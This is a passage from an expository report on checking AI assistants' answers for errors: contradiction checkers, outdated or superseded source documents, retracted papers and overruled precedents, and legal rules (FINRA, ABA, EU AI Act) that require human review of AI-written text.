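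To compare CLAIRE with other methods, the team built WikiCollide, a set of 955 facts that people had labelled with CLAIRE's help. About 35% of them are inconsistent. The main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen inconsistent fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one. A perfect system has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

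The CLAIRE agent scored an AUROC of 75.1% on the test half of WikiCollide. A simpler system that searched once and made one judgement scored 73.0%, so the agent's extra work added only about two points. WikiCollide is probably harder than a random sample of claims, because a lightweight filter had already removed most of the obviously consistent facts. AUROC also doesn't measure precision at a particular threshold, which depends partly on the base rate.

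Numerical discrepancies account for 54.7% of the inconsistencies in WikiCollide. The figures differ by one unit, often a year, in 23.0% of all cases and by more in 31.7%. Another 17.5% are logical contradictions. The rest involve definitions (10.6%), the timing or order of events (7.9%), the identity of people, organisations or places (6.0%), categories (2.1%) and locations (1.2%).

Eight experienced Wikipedia editors also tried CLAIRE as a browser extension. Each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with the extension, and 30 minutes on a different article with any other tools they liked. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight felt more confident with it. The result is encouraging, but the sample was small, and the researchers had picked articles they knew contained several inconsistencies. In a collection with few errors,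 editors would spend more of their time on false alarms, which some participants already complained about.

### Contradictions that people had tagged

An automatic filter chose the facts in WikiCollide, and the people who labelled them worked from evidence that CLAIRE had gathered, so the dataset may contain few of the contradictions that such systems tend to miss. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) started instead from warning tags that Wikipedia's editors had placed on passages they considered contradictory. The researchers examined 261 tags and found 130 valid, a precision of about 50%, which is close to CLAIRE's. Some of the rejected tags may have been right when an editor placed them, because Semnani and colleagues found that editors had since resolved many tagged cases.

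From the valid tags, the team wrote 253 test questions, each with two passages that give different answers. In 36% of them, the reader has to infer the contradiction. In one, a passage gives the number of *Lusitania* survivors, and the other says that 1,195 of the 1,959 people on board died, which leaves 764 survivors, a different number. Contradictions that follow only by inference make up just 2.7% of WikiCollide. The two studies define their categories differently, but the filter or CLAIRE may also have missed many of these cases.

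Results on these questions also show why an organisation can't rely on the model that writes an answer to report conflicts between its sources. The best of five models from 2023 and 2024, Meta's Llama 3 70B, gave both answers and presented them as conflicting for 10% of a 48-question sample. When the model was prompted to look out for contradictions, the rate rose to 44%. The gain came almost entirely from explicit conflicts, for which the rate reached 60%, compared with 18% for implicit ones.

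### How accurate claim checkers are in 2026

The main public ranking of claim checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 sets of claims, each claim paired with a document. It ranks systems by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they catch. In November 2026, the best published score was about 79.5%, and the top five published systems were within one point of each other. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51% for GauntletScore, which their company sells, but the uncertainty in that result is about a point either way, so differences this small mean little.

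Systems with similar scores can still make very different errors. GauntletScore combines three commercial models, which Hobbs and Hinson also tested separately on a sample of 2,992 claims:

| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GauntletScore | 77.5% | 17.5% | 80.0% |
| Model A | 67.8% | 10.5% | 78.7% |
| Model B | 66.6% | 11.0% | 77.8% |
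| Model C | 79.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% |

Even Model A, the most lenient of the four, would wrongly reject at least one claim in 89% of answers with 20 supported claims if its errors were independent. The rate in practice may differ because the benchmark includes some very difficult material. The benchmark's negative label also covers every unsupported claim, so a checker that flags only contradictions would raise fewer alarms. Still, a checker near the top of the ranking isn't ready to flag whole answers at its default threshold.

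Niwa and colleagues used all three labels and varied how much text the checker had to read. They scored models by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each label and averages those scores. A perfect score is 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.78 when it received the exact passage that settled the claim, 0.72 with a longer extract from the page, and 0.71 when it had to choose among extracts from up to ten pages. Sonnet 5 fell from 0.76 to 0.71. Four smaller open models did nearly as well with the exact passage but dropped to between 0.52 and 0.62 with several pages. A test that supplies the exact passage can therefore make a weak checker look almost as good as a strong one.

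The study also found that the smaller models became much more likely to accept a claim when they were shown the full question and response alongside it. One labelled 93% of claims "supported", up from 54%. This is a reason to hide the rest of the answer from the checker, so any context it needs should go into the rewritten claim.

None of these scores is directly comparable with CLAIRE's 75.1%, because the measures differ and CLAIRE had to search all of Wikipedia.

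### Detailed traces and false alarms

Along with an answer, AI systems often give an account of the sources they consulted and the checks they made. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a procedural trace and tests how it affects a second model that reviews the answer. Five reviewing models judged restaurant recommendations against a list of requirements, such as a limited budget and good service. Each recommendation either met every requirement or broke exactly one, and the customer reviews in the prompt always included evidence of any error. The researchers wrote the traces from templates and varied only how detailed the traces were and whether each customer review named its restaurant.

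When the reviews did not name their restaurants, giving the reviewing models a detailed trace instead of none cut missed errors from 1.4% to 0% but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. The models already caught nearly all the errors without a trace, so the trace mainly made them flag more correct work.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the share of answers that are wrong. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the detailed trace would on average prevent 0.3 misses and add about 206 false alarms.

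The effect varied widely between models. With the most elaborate trace, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next rejected 96% of correct recommendations, up from 58% with no trace. Two of Anthropic's Opus models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Qwen3-Next was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one, so filtering out low-confidence flags would not have helped.

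Naming the restaurant in each review removed many of the false alarms. Qwen3-Next's false-alarm rate under the most elaborate trace fell from 96% to 65%. A checker for policy documents should likewise be given each passage with its title, subject and dates, and it usually doesn't need the writing model's account of its own work. The study covers only 19 tasks, and because the evidence was always in view, it can't show whether a persuasive trace would hide an error that takes more effort to find.

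### Where the check fails

The checker can miss the evidence altogether. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) replaced passages found by search with passages chosen by human annotators, and accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. On one set of climate claims, language models were less accurate with search results than with the claim alone.

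A fact-checking system can also fail to use evidence it has retrieved. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims from the document store to the verdict, using one small open model. When the store contained little else, a single search returned complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, although the model had received complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the model did not reach a decision, and in the other 18 a later validation rule overturned its decision.

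One claim was that Labor Day could not honour workers' contributions. The search found the sentence that refutes it, and the model reached the right conclusion in its written reasoning but entered "supported" as its verdict. A validation rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Better search would not have fixed this error. With full-size collections, however, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and more elaborate search strategies did not recover the loss. An organisation that logs the retrieved passages, the model's verdict and any later change can tell whether an error arose in the search, the verdict or the change.

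Checkers that compare numbers can raise false alarms or miss real contradictions. GauntletScore includes a rule that compares figures in a claim with those in its source. On the full benchmark, the rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. Many differences are harmless, such as a population of 4.8 million that another page rounds to 5 million. But ignoring differences of one unit would miss the off-by-one errors that make up nearly a quarter of WikiCollide's inconsistencies. The tolerance should therefore depend on the kind of figure. A population estimate can be rounded, but a spending limit should match exactly. The checker also has to convert units before comparing figures. For example, a parking charge of £30 a day agrees with one of £150 a week only if the week is counted as five days.

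Some contradictions appear only when the checker combines passages. Wikipedia's article on hieroglyphs dated the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. A second page says the sentence comes from a seal impression in the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dates that impression to about 2690 BC, in the 27th century BC. A program that compares the claim with one passage at a time will miss the conflict. Reading several passages together can reveal it, but the extra reading lowered scores in Niwa and colleagues' tests.

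Errors of scope mostly produce false alarms. Semnani and colleagues found that every system they tested confused people or things with the same name. For example, one Wikipedia article says Jonathan Browning was born in 1859, while another gives 1805 as the birth year of his father, a gunsmith also called Jonathan Browning, so the two dates don't conflict. The systems also compared facts from different periods when a claim had no date.

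The hardest mistakes to notice are those the checker shares with the model that wrote the answer. Suppose a policy gives a new rule's start date as 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April. If the writing model reads this as 4 March, a checker that reads dates the same way will confirm the error. A second study by the Czech team, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), cites earlier research on 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two of those models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance.

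Using a checker from another developer is sensible, but it may help less than expected. Pavlíček and colleagues had some models propose findings and another audit them. Replacing the auditor with a larger model, or with one from a different family, did not make the verdicts more accurate or less dependent on a single model's judgement. All the models were fairly small and were given ready-made evidence, so larger systems may behave differently.

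An organisation can test whether its checker shares blind spots with the model that writes the answers. It collects errors that reviewers have confirmed in the writing model's answers, along with errors of similar difficulty from other models, and runs the checker on both sets. If the checker misses 20% of the other models' errors but 50% of the writing model's, the two probably do, and a different checker is worth trying.

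## Detecting answers that rest on old, dormant or superseded documents

A contradiction check needs an authoritative document to compare the answer with, and many subjects in a large collection don't have one yet. The system can still flag an answer because of the document it came from. For example, if the log shows that the £150 hotel figure came from a wiki guide that the April policy replaced, the system can flag the answer without comparing any figures.

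### Age, dormancy and supersession

Document age is the time since someone published or last revised a document. A dormant document has gone unused for a long time but may still be valid. A superseded document is one that a later document has replaced, repealed, retracted or overruled. Three documents from the same public body show that each can occur without the others:

| Document | Old for its type | Dormant | Superseded |
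|---|---|---|---|
| Records retention policy from 2009, which staff open every week and the owner confirmed in January | Yes | No | No |
| Relocation guide from 18 months ago, which nobody has opened for 17 months because nobody has relocated | No | Yes | No |
| Parking rules from June 2026, which new rules replaced in September but the intranet home page still links to | No | No | Yes |

Only supersession means that a document no longer applies, though it may still be the right source for a question about an earlier date. Age and dormancy are weaker evidence, but they matter because a rule can change without anyone recording it, which is more likely when nobody has looked at the document for years.

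### How the measurements mislead

A file's revision date is easy to collect, but it can easily become wrong. For example, moving an organisation's files to a new system can give them all the same date, so a guide from 2014 looks new. If thousands of files share one date, this has probably happened, and the program should take each document's date from its text or from the old system's records.

Correct dates can mislead too, because most edits are minor. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, fetched the same web pages repeatedly over a week. They then used a small language model to judge 396 cases in which a page's main content had changed. Only 34% of the changes affected the answer to the question that had led to the page, though this figure is rough because the model was small.

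Many of the visits recorded in access logs come from programs. An AI crawler, a search indexer or a backup tool may open every page each night, which makes dormant documents look active. Counting distinct people and excluding automated accounts removes most of this error. Documents in use can also look dormant, increasingly so as staff come to rely on the assistant. For example, staff may ask the assistant about the travel policy instead of opening it, so the policy looks dormant while it supports dozens of answers a week. The system should log use by people and use by the assistant separately.

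Citations are common in science and law but rare in internal documents. They accumulate slowly, so a new document has few. Authors also cite work to criticise it.

A status register is the most direct measure, but its entries can be wrong or missing. American lawyers use commercial registers called citators, whose editors record how later cases have treated each precedent. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) cites two studies which found that these services missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments. If professional editors make such mistakes, an office spreadsheet will contain some too. A document with no entry should be marked "unknown", because a missing entry doesn't show that the document is in force.

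### Two scores for age

A document's age percentile is the percentage of other documents of its type that are newer. For example, if the public body has 81 policies and 60 of the other 80 are newer than a six-year-old policy, that policy is at the 75th percentile. A staff bulletin of the same age might be at the 99th percentile for bulletins.

The percentile requires only dates, and it accounts for policies lasting longer than bulletins. But it only ranks documents, so one always ranks as the oldest even if all are current. It also fails when all documents of a type have aged together. In the Icelandic archive, the percentile would have rated the articles from 2013 as young.

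The half-life score estimates the chance that a document has gone out of date:

P(outdated) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the time since the document was last known to be current, and *h* is the half-life, the time in which half the documents of that type go out of date. If *h* is five years, the score is 24% at two years, 50% at five and 75% at ten.

The formula assumes that documents go out of date at a constant rate. With a five-year half-life, a document that is still current has a 13% chance of going out of date in the next year, whether it is one year old or 20. If that assumption holds, a document its owner has just confirmed is as safe as a new one, and *t* can be counted from the "last confirmed" date. The retention policy from 2009 would then score about 10%, because its owner confirmed it nine months ago. It would score about 90% if *t* were counted from 2009.

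The rate at which documents go out of date is often not constant. If an organisation rewrites its policies every three years, few go out of date in the first two years and many do in the third. In a collection that mixes short-lived and long-lived documents, the rate falls with age. Suppose half the documents have a half-life of one year and half have one of 20 years. About 27% go out of date in the first year. After ten years, nearly all the documents that are still current are long-lived, and about 3% of them go out of date each year. A single half-life for the whole collection would overstate the risk for its oldest documents, which is a reason to estimate *h* separately for each type of document.

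### How long documents stay current

Medicine has some of the best data on how long advice lasts, because guideline bodies record when and why they change it. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,182 recommendations from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). The median recommendation lasted 739 days before it was updated or withdrawn. Advice on drugs lasted 335 days and advice on other treatments 775, so even one set of guidelines can need several half-lives. An earlier study it cites found a median of 60 months for NICE's full guidelines, so five years is a realistic half-life for a clinical guideline in ordinary times.

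The constant-rate assumption fits these data badly. Half of the COVID-19 recommendations had been updated or withdrawn after 739 days, so at a constant rate it would have taken 1,478 days to reach three quarters. It took 781 days, only six weeks longer than the first half, probably because NICE updated or withdrew many of them together.

American guidelines show a similar pattern. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reports an estimate by Shekelle and colleagues, based on 17 guidelines, that about one in ten would be out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8. A constant rate with the same half-life would put 35% out of date at 3.6 years, so the constant-rate formula would flag too many of these guidelines in the early years.

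The formula does better on systematic reviews, which summarise all the research on a question. Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?*, followed 100 of them and found a median of 5.5 years before new evidence called for an update. For 23% of the reviews, that evidence appeared within two years, close to the 22% the formula gives.

"Outdated" has a loose meaning in these studies. *Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations*, the plan for a similar study, treats a recommendation as outdated once the first important new study that might change it is published, even though the old advice may turn out to be right. McFarlane and colleagues counted any update, including 163 minor ones that, for example, changed a link or clarified the wording.

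Web pages show how much the result depends on the definition. Mansoor and colleagues fitted the same formula to page changes and got half-lives of three hours for pages about live scores and prices, 16 days for company and policy facts, and 22 days for historical facts and definitions. Pages about history change this quickly even though the facts on them mostly stay the same.

An organisation can estimate *h* from its own register. The quick method is to add up the years that all documents of a type have been in force, divide by the number that went out of date, and multiply by 0.69. If 60 policies went out of date over a total of 600 policy-years, *h* is about 6.9 years. This too assumes that documents go out of date at a constant rate. With the totals from the NICE study, the method gives 448 days, far below the measured median of 739. A survival curve, which plots the share of documents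 still in force at each age, doesn't need that assumption and also properly accounts for documents that are still in force.

Some search systems use the same formula to rank new documents above old ones. The version in Grofsky (2025), *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, combines closeness in meaning with a recency score that halves every 14 days by default. On descriptions of software vulnerabilities, it put the newest relevant item in the top ten for 60% of queries, compared with none when the search used meaning alone. On computer login records, it found the newest item every time after tuning, but never with settings carried over from another dataset. A 14-day half-life suits security alerts, but it would give a year-old travel policy a recency score of practically zero.

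### What an outdated document does to an answer

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tests whether a model that can answer a question correctly still does so when given an outdated document. It uses 317 reversals, cases in which an official source changed its position, from medicine (87), law (100), software (60) and the rules of online platforms (70). One example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end judges' deference to federal agencies, which overturned a 40-year-old precedent.

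The researchers first asked the model each question without any document. If it answered correctly, they asked again with one outdated document in the prompt. The document's content came from a real, dated source and had once been correct.

Without an instruction to trust the outdated document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers after seeing it, and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. These figures come from only 53 and 51 questions, but the increase is too large to be chance. Assistants such as GOV.UK Chat tell the model to answer only from the retrieved text, so the higher rates probably better predict how they would behave. When the document was current, the models followed it in 97% to 100% of trials.

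Stronger models are vulnerable too. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without a document. But one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The paper's main text doesn't state whether the prompt told GPT-5.5 to follow the document, so the result can't be compared directly with the 30% and 37%.

The experiment suggests that, for subjects of public knowledge, the system can also ask the model the same question without documents and treat a different answer as a reason to check the source's status. This won't help with the hotel limit, which the model can only learn from the documents. The signal is also weakest for recent changes. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 76% of questions about recent medical reversals correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 87%.

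### When dates help

Telling a model today's date may not be enough to stop it relying on an outdated document. For each of 50 reversals with a clear end date, Ahmed and colleagues showed four models the same old document twice, once with a date on which it still applied and once with a later date. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the document had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model switched correctly in 47 when a sentence gave the end date and in all 50 when a small table did. Smaller models improved less.

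The assistant should therefore put the validity interval from the register into the prompt next to each passage, as in "in force from 1 April 2023 to 31 March 2026".

Dates are more useful when the model can see both versions. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested 892 facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. Search by meaning ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the test questions, because the old and new statements look almost alike. Sorting the two closest results by date put the current version first 93% of the time. But the old version was still among the five statements the model saw, and one of the two models tested fell from 56% correct to 33%. Showing the year beside each statement raised that model's accuracy to 96%, and removing old versions from the store raised it to 98% without the years.

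Results on longer texts are less encouraging. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and wrote about 96,000 questions from them. They gave three models the current date and the date of each document's last edit, and told them to prefer the newest information. Even when the search had found the current passage, including an outdated one cut performance by at least 20%. When the search found only outdated passages, the models did worse than with no relevant passage at all, because they gave confident wrong answers instead of "I don't know".

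The results may differ from StaleBench's partly because Murshed attached a year to each fact, while Ouyang and colleagues gave the date of the last edit to a whole article. Their passages were also longer, and their models date from 2024.

Ranking documents by recency as well as relevance helps a little. Ahmed and colleagues tried this with one current and two outdated documents in their search step. It cut the rate of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The gain was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated documents to the top. Where the register gives a document's status, excluding superseded versions from the search is more effective.

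### When the assistant's copy is out of date

An assistant usually searches a copy of the organisation's documents, which can be out of date even when the original is current. If HR publishes version 4 of the leave policy on Monday and the search index does not update until Sunday, the assistant will give the old rule all week. The document register shows version 4 as current, so a check of only the document's status would miss the error.

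*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) measured errors caused by outdated data, using simulated records of a company's software licences. An assistant answered 180 questions from stored copies of the records. An error counted as a freshness error if the answer had been right when the system last refreshed those copies.

With scheduled updates, copies first made 1, 14 and 28 days earlier produced 7, 4 and 4 freshness errors, respectively. When Singh and colleagues turned the updates off, the 1-day-old copy still produced 7, but the 28-day-old copy produced 45. They conclude that staleness depends on the refresh schedule rather than the age of the copy. The counts are small and come from one model and invented data, but the gap between 4 and 45 is hard to attribute to chance.

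The risk depends on both how often the data changes and how often the system refreshes it. Prices, refreshed every seven days, caused 14 of the 15 errors under scheduled updates. Contract terms, refreshed every 30 days, caused only one because they rarely changed. Multiplying the refresh interval by the rate of change gives the expected number of changes that a copy is missing just before its next update. With monthly updates, that number is about 0.01 for a policy with a five-year half-life and about two for a price that changes every two weeks. The system should log when it last refreshed each document and treat a missed update as a signal for every answer that used the old copy.

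### Retracted papers and overruled precedents

A journal retracts a paper by withdrawing it after publication, usually because of errors or misconduct. A court overrules a precedent by declaring that an earlier decision is no longer binding. Both events are public, so one might expect an AI model's answers to reflect them.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models about 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention online. The models had no web access and were given only the title and abstract. They failed to identify 82% to 88% of the papers as retracted, although the papers were retracted well before the models' training data ended.

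Given the full text of papers that no journal had retracted, the models wrongly claimed a retraction in only about 0.1% of their answers, though they sometimes invented a detailed retraction notice as well. They recognized retractions far more reliably from a label in the text than from memory. Three papers in the same test happened to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models noticed it in eight of nine cases.

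Models also fail to mention retractions when nobody asks about them. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT 4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers and never mentioned the problems. In another study it cites, three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted stem cell articles in their answers.

The paper proposes scoring such failures as one minus the fraction of an answer's supporting citations that are to retracted papers and carry no warning. An answer with ten supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper without a warning, scores 0.9. The score is useful for comparing systems, but a 0.9 can be misleading when deciding what to flag, because the retracted paper may support the answer's main claim. A single unlabelled retraction is enough reason to flag an answer. A historical account that identifies a paper as retracted doesn't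 need a flag.

Language models often fail to identify every precedent that a judgment overruled. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that had explicitly overruled earlier cases. The best two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, named every overruled case correctly for 73% and 71% of 236 opinions. GPT-5 was right for 82% of opinions since 1954 but only 35% of those from 1810 to 1881, a sample of just 17. When given the names of both cases and asked whether one had overruled the other, GPT-5 wrongly answered "false" 55 times.

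Demir and Canbaz tested a broader task, in which models read how a later case discusses an earlier one and choose among five labels, from neutral to invalidated. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 79% right overall. It missed nine of the 30 invalidated precedents, the category in which a miss is most harmful to a lawyer.

All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but an organisation doesn't need to depend on that. For a published paper or judgment, the system can take the identifier from the citation and look up its status in a retraction database or a citator. The lookup is inexpensive and leaves a record. A language model is more useful for building the register. It can read new judgments and policies and suggest which older ones they replace, and a person then confirms each suggestion.

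The system should repeat the lookup after the assistant has answered, because a journal may later retract a paper that the assistant cited. The system can then use the log of sources to find which saved answers to flag.

### The case for old sources

The English Bill of Rights of 1689 is still in force, but with a five-year half-life, the formula would put the chance that it is outdated at practically 100%. A statute applies until a legislature repeals or amends it, so its age is no evidence against it. Founding papers in science are similar. Every later study of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings thunderstorms to western Europe, builds on a 1968 paper that first described the mechanism. An answer that cites the 1968 paper for that mechanism has the best available source.

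AI search tools already tend to favour recent work. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five tools to find 102 known articles on the Spanish plume. Together the tools found 78% of those published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Flagging answers because their sources are old would discourage the use of the older articles that the tools do find.

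Much of the gap came from limited access. When the researchers logged in to a university library, the coding agent Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and it found about the same share of those from before 2000 as of those from 2020 onwards. Another agent, Claude Code, found 79 instead of 15, but still only 39% of the articles from before 2000. Some older articles exist online only as scanned images, which a text search can't read.

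The same thing happens inside organisations. A scanned policy from 1998 may be dormant because the search box can't find it, and staff who need it may not know it exists. When a search fault is the reason a policy goes unused, its disuse isn't evidence about the policy itself.

Some papers lie unused for decades and then become important. Researchers call them sleeping beauties. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, measure how long and how deeply a paper slept. They plot its citations per year and draw a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. The beauty coefficient *B* adds up how far the real count falls below that line:

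*B* = Σ (*L*ₜ − *c*ₜ) ÷ max(1, *c*ₜ)

The sum runs from publication to the peak year, *c*ₜ is the number of citations in year *t*, and *L*ₜ is the height of the line in that year. Suppose a paper gets no citations from year 0 to year 9 and 20 in year 10. The line rises by two a year, so the gaps are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and *B* is 90. A paper whose yearly citations rise steadily by two until they reach 20 has a *B* of zero. One of the highest scores in the study belongs to a 1958 paper on making graphite oxide, which drew far more attention once graphene research grew rapidly in the 2000s.

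The coefficient identifies a sleeping beauty only after its citations have risen. Until then, its citation record looks the same as that of a rightly ignored paper, so no measure of disuse can distinguish the two.

### When to flag the answer and when to check the document

Flagging every answer that rests on an old document wastes reviewers' time. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers rest on documents more than five years old, and 20 of the 200 are wrong because a later rule applies. Flagging by age alone would have a precision of 10%. But if the 200 answers draw on only 40 documents, asking the owners whether those 40 still apply would resolve all 200 flags, just as settling a conflict between two sources resolves every flag it caused.

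A status check means asking the document's owner whether it still applies and, if not, what replaced it. The reply goes into the register. The rule below uses a status check whenever the doubt is about the document rather than the particular answer.

| What the system knows about the source | What it does |
|---|---|
| The source did not apply on the date the question concerns | Flags the answer |
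| The source applies, and its owner has confirmed it recently | Nothing, whatever its age or use |
| Its status is unknown, and it is old for its type or dormant | Requests a status check |
| Its status is unknown, its half-life score is above 50%, and the main claim rests on it alone | Flags the answer and requests a status check |

Only the rule in the last row flags an answer for age alone, and it should apply only to document types with a measured half-life. Prices, fees, drug advice and software instructions are likely candidates. A fee list with a half-life of one year, last confirmed 18 months ago, scores 65%. Statutes and founding documents should get a status lookup instead of a half-life. The 50% threshold is a starting point, and an organisation may want a lower one where errors have serious consequences.

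The score is the chance that something in the document has changed, which is higher than the chance that the answer is wrong. For example, a new edition of a 40-page policy may leave the hotel limit unchanged. The system can use its claim-by-claim check to see whether the main claim rests on the document alone or is also supported by a current source.

Dormancy never flags an answer by itself under this rule. Arguably it should count for more, because people who use a document notice and report its mistakes, while an error in a document that nobody opens can survive until an assistant repeats it. But direct evidence is lacking. *Stale-Document Poisoning*, *HoH*, *StaleBench* and *ChurnBench* all vary whether the evidence is current, but none records whether people had been using the documents, so they can't show whether answers from dormant documents are wrong more often than answers from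 frequently used ones of the same type, age and status.

An organisation with good access logs could test whether dormancy predicts errors by having reviewers check a sample of answers that rest on dormant documents and a matching sample from documents in regular use, without knowing which is which. If the error rate is clearly higher for dormant documents, the organisation can add dormancy to the signals that flag an answer. Until then, dormancy is best used to decide which document owners to contact first, starting with the owners of dormant documents that the assistant has recently begun to cite.

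## Identifying subjects where law or the cost of error calls for review

The contradiction and source checks look for evidence that an answer is wrong, while the subject of an answer indicates how much harm an error would do. Suppose one employee asks the public body's assistant when the canteen closes, and another asks how much paracetamol they can take for a headache. The canteen answer may be more likely to be wrong, because the hours change often, but a mistake would only make someone miss lunch. A mistake in the dose could damage the other employee's liver.

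An answer's subject is a poor signal of error when judged by precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers concern medicines, and 2% of them are wrong, the same share as in the rest. Flagging all 50 would catch one wrong answer on average, no more than reading 50 answers at random. The only reason to flag them is the possible consequences of that one error, so an organisation shouldn't drop these flags because most of the flagged answers turn out to be correct.

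### Mandatory review and a lower threshold

A subject can affect review in two ways. Under mandatory review, a person reads every answer on the subject, regardless of its score. For sensitive subjects that don't require mandatory review, the system lowers the threshold for flagging an answer, so weaker evidence of an error is enough.

Suppose the combined score runs from 0 to 1, and the system flags ordinary answers above 0.6 and sensitive ones above 0.2. An answer about parental leave that scores 0.3 goes to a reviewer, while an answer about parking with the same score doesn't. If the organisation requires review of every press statement, even one that scores 0 goes to a reviewer.

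The rule for mandatory review should be separate from the score. If the system only added points for a mandatory subject, a later change to the weights could unintentionally cancel them. When reviewers fall behind, the system should hold outputs on mandatory subjects until someone has read them.

Mandatory review takes reviewers' time even when nothing suggests an error, so each subject that requires it needs a recorded reason. The reason can be a law or the organisation's judgement that a mistake would be too serious to risk.

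### Rules that call for a person to read the text

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, regulates what they write to investors. Under its Rule 2210 as it stood in 2025, a registered principal (a supervisor with a specific qualification) had to approve most retail communications before the firm used them or filed them with FINRA. A retail communication was written material that reached more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Messages to fewer people counted as correspondence, which the firm had to supervise but not approve in advance. The same AI-written paragraph about a fund would therefore need approval in a newsletter but not in an email to one client. A firm should check the current text before building the rule into its software.

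American lawyers have a comparable duty for court filings. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advised that lawyers must review AI-generated analysis and citations, and correct any errors, before submitting them to a court. The opinion makes no exception for output that has passed an automated check. It is advisory, and states and courts set the binding rules.

Under Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, deployers (organisations that use an AI system) must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

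The European Commission (2026) interprets "published" fairly narrowly in its full guidelines. The text must be open to a large and indefinite number of readers, which excludes pages on an internal network and a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked can see. The rule would therefore not cover the hotel answer, but it covers a weather service's storm warning on social media and a newspaper's AI-generated summary of an article about a town council.

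The guidelines also require the reviewer to have relevant knowledge and to examine the substance of the text, which includes checking its facts. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval don't count. If an AI system makes a substantive change after a person has signed off the text, the exemption no longer applies.

Flagging some AI-written texts for review doesn't remove the need to label the rest. Suppose a city in the EU publishes 200 AI-written notices a month, and its detectors flag 30 for review. Those 30 can appear without an AI label once someone has reviewed them and taken editorial responsibility. The other 170 need a label, however low their scores, because an automated check is not a human review. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit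 is the lower of the two.

A label satisfies the law but doesn't correct errors, such as the wrong day in a storm warning, so the city may still want someone to read the notices that could do the most harm.

### Rules that require oversight without reading every output

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns high-risk systems, which include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A system that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but an assistant that explains leave rules probably isn't.

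The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must build in the necessary measures or identify ones for the deployer to carry out.

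The article doesn't require anyone to read each output. It comes closest with remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement need not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if the law treats it as disproportionate.

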